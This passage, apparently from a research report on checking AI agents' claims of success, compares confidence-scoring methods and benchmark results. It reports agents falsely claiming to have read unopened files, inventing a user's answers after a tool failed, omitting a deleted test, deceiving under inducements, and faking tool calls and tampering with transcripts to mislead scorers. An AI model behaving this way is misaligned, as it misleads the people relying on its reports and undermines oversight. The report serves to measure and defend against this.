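| | SQL | 71% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| | Python | 51% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Bash | 30% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| | SQL | 67% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| | Python | 47% | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
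| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Bash | 23% | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| | SQL | 50% | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| | Python | 36% | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

ARP had the highest AUROC in eight of the nine cases and averaged 0.76. HTC and LTD both averaged 0.70, so measuring how activations move was no better overall than using token probabilities well. ARP's advantage came from the content of the activations.

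Ranking the methods by ECE would have put a different one first. For DeepSeek on the Python tasks, token probability had the lowest ECE in the study, 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.52. Its confidence scores did little more than repeat the overall success rate, like the agent that writes "70%" for every refund.

Mammen and colleagues didn't compare ARP with stated confidence, so we don't know how much it would improve on asking these agents how confident they are. They also recorded only one run per task, so ARP may be detecting hard tasks more than runs that went wrong. Detecting hard tasks was the main thing Hathidara's agent learned.

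### Access to the model

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can read the activations ARP needs, and ARP's calculation would take less than a twentieth of a millisecond. Customers of closed models can't read activations. HTC needs only token probabilities, but many providers hide those too. Classifiers that read only the text of a run need neither.

Another workaround is to take token probabilities from a different model. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* with agents running on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, using Qwen-3.8 27B to calculate the probability of each agent's final action. The scores had an AUROC of 0.47 on software repairs, 0.61 on office workflows and 0.46 on tasks that required specialized skills. ECE on the repairs was only 0.10 because the scores clustered near the agents' success rate.

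### Combining the steps into one grade

HTC and ARP produce one probability for the whole run. Other methods produce a confidence for each step, and these must be combined to get one for the run. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules for combining them: take the last confidence, the average or the lowest. The agents in that paper stated their step confidences in words and numbers, but the same rules work on token probabilities.

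Suppose a refund takes four steps, and the agent's confidence that it got each step right is as follows.

| Step | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Find the order the customer means | 60% |
| 2. Work out the amount | 90% |
| 3. Send the refund | 95% |
| 4. Read the record back | 95% |

The shop labels a confidence of 90% or more "very likely", 70% to 90% "likely" and 40% to 70% "doubtful". Taking the last confidence (95%) gives "very likely", taking the average (85%) gives "likely", and taking the lowest (60%) gives "doubtful".

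The agent was unsure at step 1 because the customer has two similar orders. If it picked the wrong one, it could carry out every later step perfectly and still refund the wrong order. When every step has to be right and the step confidences are accurate, the chance of success can't exceed the lowest of them, 60%. It also can't be below 40%, which is 100% minus the four chances of error (40%, 10%, 5% and 5%). If errors at different steps are independent, the chance is the product, 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 49%. The average and the last confidence are both far too high.

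The lowest confidence is therefore the best of the three rules for a task that one bad step ruins, though it is still somewhat too high. Multiplying the confidences of all the steps gives a lower figure, but it falls quickly in long runs. Twenty steps at 95% give only 36%, which is too low if the agent can notice and fix its mistakes.

Using the last step's confidence makes more sense when a later step can catch an earlier error. If the agent compares the order with the customer's message at step 4, its 95% confidence there can account for the doubt from step 1. Multiplying the confidences would also count the same risk repeatedly if each one is already a forecast for the whole run. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* uses such forecasts because several different actions may be acceptable at any one step.

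Zhang, Choubey and colleagues tested the rules on 140 household tasks (ALFWorld) and 140 online shopping tasks (WebShop). These are the results for a standard agent.

| Rule | ALFWorld: ECE | ALFWorld: AUROC | WebShop: ECE | WebShop: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Lowest | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

The lowest confidence was slightly better calibrated but much worse at separating successes from failures. An agent can be unsure where an object is early in a household task and then find it, but the lowest confidence still reflects that early doubt. The last confidence may also have a high AUROC partly because runs were limited to 50 steps, and an agent still searching at step 50 has plainly not finished. If a refund agent ended every run by claiming success, the shop would not have this clue.

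In the same study, when an agent's confidence in a step fell below a threshold, it generated three new proposals and chose among them. Together with a memory of the agent's earlier uncertainty, this raised the success rate from 64% to 74% on ALFWorld and from 29% to 43% on WebShop. But reconsidering often raised confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, so the verifier should be careful with confidence that rose after the agent reconsidered.

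With token probabilities, it is even harder to predict which rule will work. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested five models on four sets of tool-use tasks, including customer service for airlines, shops and telecom companies. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, averaging over the steps gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using only the first step gave 0.23, so failures usually had higher confidence than successes. In the main results, 91 of the 240 combinations of model, task set, score and rule were worse than guessing. A shop should test any of these rules for token probabilities on its own runs before adopting it.

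One reason may be that the rules treat all steps alike. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, argues that choosing a tool, filling in its inputs and interpreting its result involve different kinds of uncertainty, but has not yet tested this on agents.

### New tasks and new models

HTC, LTD and ARP have to learn from runs with known outcomes, so their value depends partly on how well they work on other kinds of runs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu fitted HTC to one benchmark and applied it unchanged to another. The table compares the results with those of a version fitted to the second benchmark.

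| Fitted to | Applied to | ECE, moved | ECE, fitted directly | AUROC, moved | AUROC, fitted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the last row, HTC ranked the HLE runs just as well as the version fitted to them, but its probabilities were off by an average of 50 percentage points. A shop could keep the 48 weights and refit only the final conversion from score to probability. That conversion can have as few as two fitted numbers, so refitting it should take far fewer labeled refunds.

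Fitting HTC to seven benchmarks at once helped it transfer to new tasks. On GAIA, a set of difficult assistant tasks it was not fitted to, this version had an ECE of 0.12, compared with 0.14 for a version fitted to GAIA's own 165 tasks. But its AUROC was also lower, at 0.65 compared with 0.69.

These tests transferred HTC between benchmarks but not between models. Mammen and colleagues refitted it for each of their models, so their results support the choice of features but don't show that weights fitted to one model would work for another. Activation methods will probably transfer less well between models, because ARP's weights refer to directions in one model's activations. A new model would need a new probe and new labeled runs. Mammen and colleagues fitted and tested each probe within a single model and environment.

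King and colleagues use no labeled runs, but their method still asks a model for its confidence. A second model splits "the task succeeded" into smaller claims that must all be true. For a refund, the claims might be that the agent chose the right order and that it sent the right amount. The model finds evidence for or against each claim in the trajectory and estimates each claim's probability separately. The method then multiplies the estimates.

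With Qwen-3.8 27B as the second model, the method gave an ECE of 0.09 to 0.13 on three benchmarks, compared with 0.18 to 0.49 when the same model gave a single overall estimate. AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.57 on software repairs and barely changed on the other two benchmarks. The Brier scores of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 were about what a forecaster would get by always stating each benchmark's success rate. But a team with a new agent doesn't yet know the agent's success rate, so the method could be useful until enough outcomes have come in to estimate it.

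### Correcting or replacing the stated grade

A computed probability isn't always better than asking the model. In Bouchard and Chauhan's experiments, models' assessments of their own finished runs had an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for token probabilities. These averages use the best version of each method in every case, which probably favors the token-probability scores because there were many more versions of them to choose from.

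Agreement between repeated runs predicted success about as well as self-assessment. When the researchers ran each task three more times and compared the kinds of action the agent took, AUROC averaged 0.71. A shop can't send the same refund three more times to check for agreement, so it would need a test copy of its payment system.

Replacing the stated grade with a computed score makes sense when the grade carries no information, as with the design agent that reported a confidence of 1.0 whether or not it had succeeded. If the grade is informative, a computed score can still help by separating actions that received the same grade. Suppose that, of the 200 refunds the shop's agent graded "very likely", the 50 with the lowest computed scores included 28 of the 60 failures, leaving 32 among the other 150.

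| "Very likely" refunds | Reports | Failed | Average loss if unchecked, at $15 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest computed scores | 50 | 56% | $8.40 |
| The rest | 150 | 21% | $3.20 |

If each check costs $5, a shop using only the grade would accept all 200 refunds without checking them. Checking the 50 with the lowest scores would cost $250 and prevent $420 in losses, a net saving of $170. The shop should confirm this split on new refunds before relying on it, because a score that adds no information to the grade would not separate riskier refunds from safer ones within the group.

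## Claims of success compared with what happened

How much a shop gains from grades, computed scores and checks depends on how often its agent's plain claims of success are false. Researchers measure this by checking the trajectory to see whether the agent did the work it reported, or the state of the environment after the run to see whether the work succeeded.

### Reviews of files the agent never opened

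*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduces OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of 100 to 519 files and writes a one-page brief. The tasks are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a decision on releasing a payments service, a check of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next round of work. The researchers asked each agent how it had scoped its review and gave it no reason to lie. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs.

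A program counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to that file had reached the agent. Even by this lenient test, agents left files unopened in 67.9% of runs. A judge model then sorted the incomplete reviews by what the agent had told the user. These are the counts for seven of the models, each out of 100 runs.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
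|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

Across all 12 models, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, and most of those contained a false claim. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of 240 proofs and wrote that it had read all 240 in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false claims. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them.

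Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. Even if they also made the claim in all 366 complete reviews, it would have been true only 47% of the time. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it still saw less than half of the lines.

The researchers had planted one to four defects in each collection. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%. This comparison pools tasks of different difficulty, so unread files may not explain the whole difference. Agents that admitted that their review was incomplete missed 76.8%, partly because many of them were checking proofs, where the defects were hard to find. An honest report is therefore not a sign of better work, but readers can learn from it that something may be missing.

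These rates come from reviews that the researchers made long and tedious because agents didn't reliably overclaim on simpler collections. A shop therefore shouldn't expect similar rates for single refunds.

OverclaimBench provides no direct evidence on whether the models knew their reports were misleading. It tests only whether the report contradicts the trajectory, and the researchers didn't question the agents afterwards. An accurate report was possible, since agents admitted the gap in about a fifth of the incomplete reviews. But some false claims may have been sincere. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, in the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and said it had checked the argument line by line. It may have recognized a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file.

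A simple follow-up could ask each agent, in a separate question, which files it had opened. If agents that had just claimed a full review answered correctly, the problem would be in how they write reports, and a more specific question might fix much of it.

### Websites that forge a success message

Nothing in OverclaimBench's environment misled the agents. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on websites changed in ways that could mislead them. They gave six browser agents 519 tasks on seven websites, once on the normal site and once after a change such as a decoy record, a slow response or a forged success message. A competent user could notice each change and work around it. A program scored each run from the website's stored data, regardless of what the agent reported.

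In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for a shopping order. The researchers' software sent back the success code 200 but left the order unchanged. The agent declared the run finished without checking the order again, which would have shown that the return had not gone through. The researchers forged successes like this one in 504 runs, and 70% of those runs failed. The failure rate ranged from 62% to 94% depending on the model.

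The next table covers all kinds of changes to the websites, and the last column is calculated from each agent's pass rate.

| Agent | Runs it declared finished | Failed, of those declared finished | Failed, of all runs on changed sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99–100% | 54% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99–100% | 57% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99–100% | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99–100% | 85% | 85% |
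| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 65% | 55% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 65% | 58% | 72% |

The two failure rates are almost the same for the Gemini and GPT agents, because a declaration that the run is finished gives the verifier no information when an agent always makes it. The Claude agents' declarations were somewhat informative, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, roughly the same as for a report of "very likely" from the invented shop's agent.

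Declaring a run finished is not always a claim of success, since an agent can also stop after giving up. Most of these endings do look like claims, though. Where an agent declared a run finished with a required change missing, its last piece of reasoning contained a word such as "saved" or "submitted" 77% of the time. (This figure also includes three agents that worked only from screenshots.)

The changes lowered people's first-attempt pass rate by 10 points on a subset of 140 tasks, compared with drops of 18 to 28 points for the six agents on the full set.

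### Tools that return nothing usable

A tool can also fail to supply what the agent needs. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents tasks with broken tools, missing files and similar obstacles, and found that agents sometimes hid the obstacle and reported success. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied which failures lead to false reports. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made every tool call return something unusable. They counted a reply as dishonest if it presented a value that the tool's result didn't support, or gave a false reason for withholding one.

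| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| "ok", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |
| "ok", with a corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "ok", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "ok", without the field needed | 14.0% |
| "ok", with no data | 8.1% |
| "ok", cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| An error code or a timeout message | 0.0% |

Overall, 14.1% of replies were dishonest, and nearly all of those stated an unsupported value. The rate of dishonest replies depended mostly on the status the tool returned. A shop can act on this without changing its agent by making its refund lookup return an error whenever the status field is blank or unreadable.

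Sethi and colleagues also tried telling the model to write a line saying either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. Dishonest replies fell to 0.87%. Instructions that only told the model to check the tool's result left the rate between 4.5% and 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that models need a named way to report failure. That is plausible, but the status-line instruction also listed the kinds of result that count as failures, and the list may have helped.

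The experiment is a weak test of the status line because every tool call in it failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have got a perfect score. Before relying on the line, a shop should check how often its agent writes "FAILED" after a lookup that worked. A missing line was also a useful warning, because replies without it contained fabrications 46% to 49% of the time.

### A status field with three values

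*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a graded report. It tested nine models on 1,532 tasks that gave them a chance to deceive someone. In one example, the agent has to download inspection documents before an aircraft's maintenance release can count as verified, but the download returns an error. The agent then writes a report stating its source, what the tool returned, what the agent did, and one of three completion states: `verified_complete`, `pending_verification` or `escalated`.

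Under the instructions, the state describes the maintenance release, not the writing of the report. Without that instruction, an agent could honestly choose `verified_complete` because it had finished the report. The three states don't form a full ordinal scale. "Verified" is higher than "pending", but "escalated" means that the agent has passed the matter on, which it might do with strong or weak evidence.

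The published rates cover every kind of deception, so they don't show how often agents chose too high a state. An agent that honestly wrote `pending_verification` but invented a location for the downloaded file would also count as deceptive. Each task had an ordinary version and one with an added inducement to deceive. These are the average deception rates for the nine models.

| Type of task | Ordinary version | With an inducement |
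|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the result | 10% | 51% |
| Coding | 10% | 37% |
| Long tasks with changing facts | 31% | 87% |

GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 2% of ordinary tool tasks but in 37% of those with an inducement, so a low rate on ordinary tasks didn't guarantee a low rate when there was an inducement.

Pressure, such as a warning that a missed deadline could lead to replacement, increased deception for every model on the tool tasks. But for seven of the nine models, it had less effect than the other inducements, which were rewards, conflicting goals and opportunities to go undetected. Rewards led to the most deception for eight of the nine. Claude Opus 5, at least, deceived less often with all four inducements (19%) than with a reward alone (59%), while its refusals rose from 24% to 57%. The model may have been more cautious because the push to cheat was obvious.

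Some of the inducements come close to asking for a false report. In the maintenance example, the added text tells the agent that users can't review the files and that it should just return the download location, although no download exists. The high rates therefore reflect the effect of badly worded requests more than how agents behave without such prompting. A shop's prompt could accidentally contain a milder version, such as an instruction to reply only with the date the customer was paid.

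### Claims in everyday coding work

Experiments like these create the conditions for failure, so they can't show how often false claims occur in normal use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce, the research organization where Zhang works. A judge model flagged a session for overselling if the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than the record supported. It marked the overselling as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into live use.

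| Sessions | Number judged | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The study's headline figure of around 2% is for the public sessions only. Across both groups, the severe rate was about 1.1%. Overselling of some kind was much more common, and Transluce's examples of it vary widely.

In a mild case, an agent added a link to a website's sidebar and listed it under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The agent had good reason to expect the link to be there, but it was wrong to say it had checked. In a severe case, an agent had to interview a user about a project, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 blank answers. The agent made up a specific decision for each one and saved them all as the user's choices. The user later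 asked where the answers had come from. A refund agent that did this might record that a customer had agreed to store credit when the customer had not.

One session is also relevant to whether agents know they are misleading people. Just before writing its report, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test. It then sent the user a summary that had a check mark beside "Integration Tests Converted" and didn't mention the removed test. One case can't show how common this is, but it is better evidence of a knowing omission than anything in OverclaimBench.

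The judge probably missed some overselling, because finding an omission requires checking the whole session. GPT-5.6 Sol acted as a second, skeptical judge of the severe cases, so false alarms are less likely among those than among the milder ones. The SWE-chat breakdown by model covers Claude models only up to Opus 4.7. It doesn't show which of them reports most honestly, because people used different models for different work.

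*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites a larger study by Tang and colleagues (2026) of 20,574 coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found in that study. This figure doesn't measure the share of sessions that contained an inaccurate self-report.

Developers now also check their own models for false claims. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards (safety reports published with new models) for the Claude 5 generation. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents (helper agents) without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic. The paper quotes no rates from these cards.

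OpenAI had already tried to train this behavior away. It traced false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading. The training may have carried over poorly because the reviews were long but possible to complete, and learning to admit that a task can't be done doesn't necessarily teach an agent to admit that it stopped early.

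### Honest failures and unreported successes

Agents report some failures reliably, especially obvious ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash never gave a dishonest reply in Sethi's main test when the tool reported an error. In an informal test of browser agents, the tester ended the login session partway through a task, and in 18 of 20 runs Mistral Small reported that the login page had come back. By contrast, in 160 ordinary runs on four small tasks in the same test, the agents falsely reported success 91 times and never reported a failure.

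A clear error message doesn't always prevent a false report. All the tool failures that Xu and colleagues built into their tasks returned explicit errors, yet the models still deceived in 2% to 24% of the ordinary tool tasks. Those tasks asked for a full written report, which leaves more room for a false statement than a question about one value does. The agent in the coding session also knew that its test had failed.

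The opposite mistake is to finish the work and never report it. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 short tasks in simulated homes, such as finding a lamp and turning it on. The agents saw only what a camera would show and were not told whether an action had worked. They had to report a status such as "success", "fail", "on" or "open" before running out of steps, and a program compared that report with the true state of the home.

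| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it and reported correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% |

InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 tasks but filed no report in 201 of them. It mostly kept moving around the home until it ran out of steps. When models did report correctly, they usually did so within two steps of reaching the goal, so more time probably wouldn't have helped much.

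Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, had the reverse problem and falsely reported completing the task in 70% of all tasks. Chen and colleagues then told the agents whenever they were too far from an object or something blocked their path. This made Claude Sonnet 4 less hasty but not much better at recognizing when it was done. Its false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its tasks without a report rose by 8.5 points and its correct completions by only 0.9.

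If an agent doesn't report whether a refund succeeded, the shop should treat this like a timeout and look up the refund before sending it again.

### Why the rates are so far apart

The rates in these studies run from under 1% to over 90%, largely because the researchers divided by different totals. Suppose an agent reports every successful refund as done, along with 80% of the failed ones. If 20 of a shop's 1,000 refunds fail in a normal month, the agent falsely reports 16 as done, which is 80% of the failures but only 1.6% of the "done" messages. If a researcher forges the payment service's replies so that 600 refunds fail, the same agent makes 480 false reports, which is still 80% of the failures but now 55% of the "done" messages.

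| Source | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench | Misleading reports | Incomplete reviews | 80% |
| OverclaimBench | Misleading reports | All reviews | 55% |
| Yin and colleagues | Failed runs | Runs on changed websites that the agent declared finished | 54–85% |
| Sethi and colleagues | Unsupported values and false excuses | Requests for which the tool returned nothing usable | 14% |
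| Xu and colleagues | Deception of any kind | Ordinary tool tasks | 10% |
| Transluce | Overselling of any kind | SWE-chat sessions | 35% |
| Transluce | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |

The choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion. In another OverclaimBench experiment, the researchers either required six of the models to delegate part of the review to subagents or forbade it. With delegation, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. But far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the share of all reviews that were misleading fell from 46% to about 30%. The share of incomplete reviews is the better measure of whether delegation makes agents more candid, but the share of all reviews matters more to a manager deciding whether to require delegation.

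The definitions also differ. OverclaimBench counts a report as false if the agent didn't do the work it describes, even if the conclusions are right. Yin and colleagues count a run as failed if the website's data is wrong, even if the agent described its steps accurately. If an agent truthfully wrote "I submitted the return and the site confirmed it" but the site's data was wrong, it would pass OverclaimBench's test and fail Yin and colleagues' test.

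### From plain claims to grades

Most of these studies recorded only a plain claim or a decision to stop, so they can't show how well an agent would use a graded scale. An agent that wrote "done" after a failed refund might have chosen either "doubtful" or "very likely" on such a scale. Sethi's status line and Xu's completion states offer some choice, but neither study reports how often actions at each level of an ordered scale had succeeded. Without those counts, nobody can calculate an AUROC or a likelihood ratio for the grades.

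The results are more relevant to evidence grades, because agents in OverclaimBench made false statements about what they had checked, such as "I read all 240 files", in more than a third of all runs. An evidence field therefore needs a program to fill it in or check it, like the one that counted opened files in the benchmark.

Even then, the agent must not be able to alter the trajectory. METR, an evaluation organization, investigated the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. It found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Some of those agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and had been testing ways to tamper with the transcripts. A shop should therefore take its record of a refund from the payment service or from logging software that the agent can't write to.

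## Trials of ways to check a claimed success

A shop that doubts its agent's claim of success can read the agent's closing message, review its trajectory, or check the payment service's record, either once or repeatedly until a deadline. Researchers have tried all of these methods, and checking the state of the environment, such as the payment record, usually worked best.

### False success in customer service

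Advani's study, the source of the $686 refund example, evaluated checks that use only what the agent wrote and did. It used 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program compared each run's final database with the state the task required, and 1,730 runs failed this test.

Advani looked for false successes by searching each run's closing message for set phrases. Wording such as "successfully" counted as a claim of completion, while "unable to process" or an offer to transfer the customer counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were labeled ambiguous. A person reviewed 200 of the labeled runs and agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

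| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also see the state of the system, so a false claim would have been easy to expose. That may explain the 3%, but telecom is the benchmark's only domain of this kind, and it differs from the rest in other ways too.

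Advani also studied AppWorld, where agents operate personal apps such as email and payments, then write "success" or "fail" in a status field. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" in all 2,602 runs in which they filled in the field, so Advani left them out because the field was useless for judging their work. The other two designs filled in the field in 1,879 failed runs and wrote "success" in 75.8% of them.

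Even so, the field carried some information for these two designs. Advani's counts imply that agents with these designs reported "success" 2,014 times, and that only 29% of those runs had succeeded. All 454 of their "fail" reports were correct. A verifier could therefore have accepted every "fail" report and checked only the "success" reports. The agents used old models, such as GPT-4o, so the rates may not hold for current agents.

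### Judges and word counts

The usual way to monitor agents is to have another model read the transcript. Advani tried five judge models with five prompts on 295 of the tau2-bench runs. Some prompts gave the judge a checklist, and others left out the agent's closing message or everything it had written. The best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. GPT-4o never did better than 0.55. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, didn't help.

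Advani concludes that the judges took confident wording as evidence of completion. Three judges gave completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher to runs where the agent claimed completion than to runs where it admitted failure, whether or not the run had succeeded. This gap is limited evidence for the conclusion, because an admission of failure is a good reason to think a run failed. Removing the agent's closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64. The wording can explain some of the judges' errors, but they also missed failures when they couldn't see the closing message.

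Advani got better results with a much simpler method, training classifiers that count words and pairs of words in the closing message and learn which ones tend to accompany false success. One of these classifiers had an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the flagged runs had succeeded, so the classifier is suitable for choosing which runs to check but not for rejecting claims.

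The classifier's advantage over the judges probably came mostly from having seen labeled runs in the same domain, which the judges had not. When it was trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse, its average AUROC was no more than 0.70. Adding 100 false successes and 100 honest failures from the new domain raised this to 0.83. A shop would have to get such labels by checking its own refunds.

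On AppWorld, a classifier that read the sequence of calls to the apps had an AUROC of 0.95 at separating failed runs in which the agent wrote "success" from failed runs in which it wrote "fail". A verifier can do that perfectly by reading the status field. Every run in the test had failed, so the result doesn't show that the classifier could tell false claims of success from true ones.

Both methods are also open to manipulation. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite honest admissions of failure as confident claims of completion, which changed the classifier's verdicts in 20% of cases and those of two judges in 24%. If a developer penalized agents for messages that the classifier flagged, the agents might learn to phrase false claims differently.

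Judges can do better when they see the result. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82% of its failed runs, and Codex did so in 71%. A fresh judge, given only the final images that the agent had already received, recognized 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. The judge would be useful only if it also accepted most of the real successes. Still, the agents had much of the evidence of failure when they made their claims.

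In the same test, telling agents whenever an individual action failed reduced the share of failed runs in which they still claimed completion only from 88% to 81%. An error flag for each call, like the one in MCP, is therefore a poor substitute for checking the final result.

### Reading the state of the environment

In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the application's state agreed with human reviewers on the results of 113 of 120 computer tasks. A model that judged the same runs from their records agreed on 95. In a case from *VeriCUA*, a user asked for one video, and the agent recorded three clips. Two judges approved the run, but a verifier that read the app's media store found the extra clips.

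A program can also reject good work if its condition is too narrow. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two people reviewed the verdicts of a benchmark's test scripts. Neither found a failed run that the scripts had accepted, but each found more than 30 successful runs that the scripts had rejected. One script looked for a new spreadsheet column only in position C, but the agent had put it in D.

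*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested a general check that avoids the work of writing a program for every kind of task. When an agent reports that it has finished, a second model receives the user's instruction and access to the machine, but can't see the agent's plan, messages or reasons for stopping. The second model has to find and inspect the result. In one run, the agent had imported 14 events into a calendar, but the checker found only 8 in the calendar's saved data.

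This check was good at finding missing or misplaced results but poor at finding wrong ones. It accepted 28 of the 29 fully correct results and 68 of the 76 flawed ones, so an acceptance would raise the chance that a result was fully correct only from 28% to 29% (a likelihood ratio of 1.08). In most of the flawed results, the agent had saved a wrong value in the right place, and the checker made the same mistake when working from the same sources. Yang and colleagues judged that a check of this kind could have caught only 14 of the 68 flawed results it accepted.

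These figures describe the final verdicts. Some agents had already gone back to fix their work after earlier rejections, and without the check the share of fully correct results fell from 26.9% to 23.1%. The check therefore helped somewhat by prompting repairs, even though its final approval was very weak evidence that the work was correct.

A refund is easier to check than most of these tasks if the checker already knows the order number and the amount. If the checker has to work out the amount from the shop's returns policy, it may misread the policy the same way the agent did.

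### A condition fixed before the run

In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) supplied the expected value in advance and kept checking for it until a deadline. They used a live service that stores files at several independently run sites, where changes can take time to spread between sites. Seven models each tried eight times to copy a file to a named site and eight times to delete a file from every site.

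Before each run, the researchers fixed a condition and a deadline of 30 seconds. For a copy, the number of bytes at the target site had to match the size of the file. For a deletion, the file's path had to be gone and no site could still hold any of its data. A program outside the agent's session then read the state every three seconds and gave one of three verdicts:

- "Fulfilled" if a reading by the deadline met the condition;
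- "Violated" if the readings were usable but none of them met it in time;
- "NotDetermined" if there were too few usable readings to decide.

By this standard, 33 of the 56 ordinary copying runs succeeded and 23 failed. Of the 56 deletions, 40 succeeded and 16 failed. In another 56 copying runs, the researchers added a 35-second delay to the transfers so that no copy could arrive in time. The table compares five ways of deciding whether to accept the work.

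| Basis for accepting | Copying: failures accepted (of 23) | Copying: successes not accepted (of 33) | Delayed copying: failures accepted (of 56) | Deletion: failures accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| No failed calls or health alarms | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| Model judge reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One reading of the state, when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
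| Readings until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

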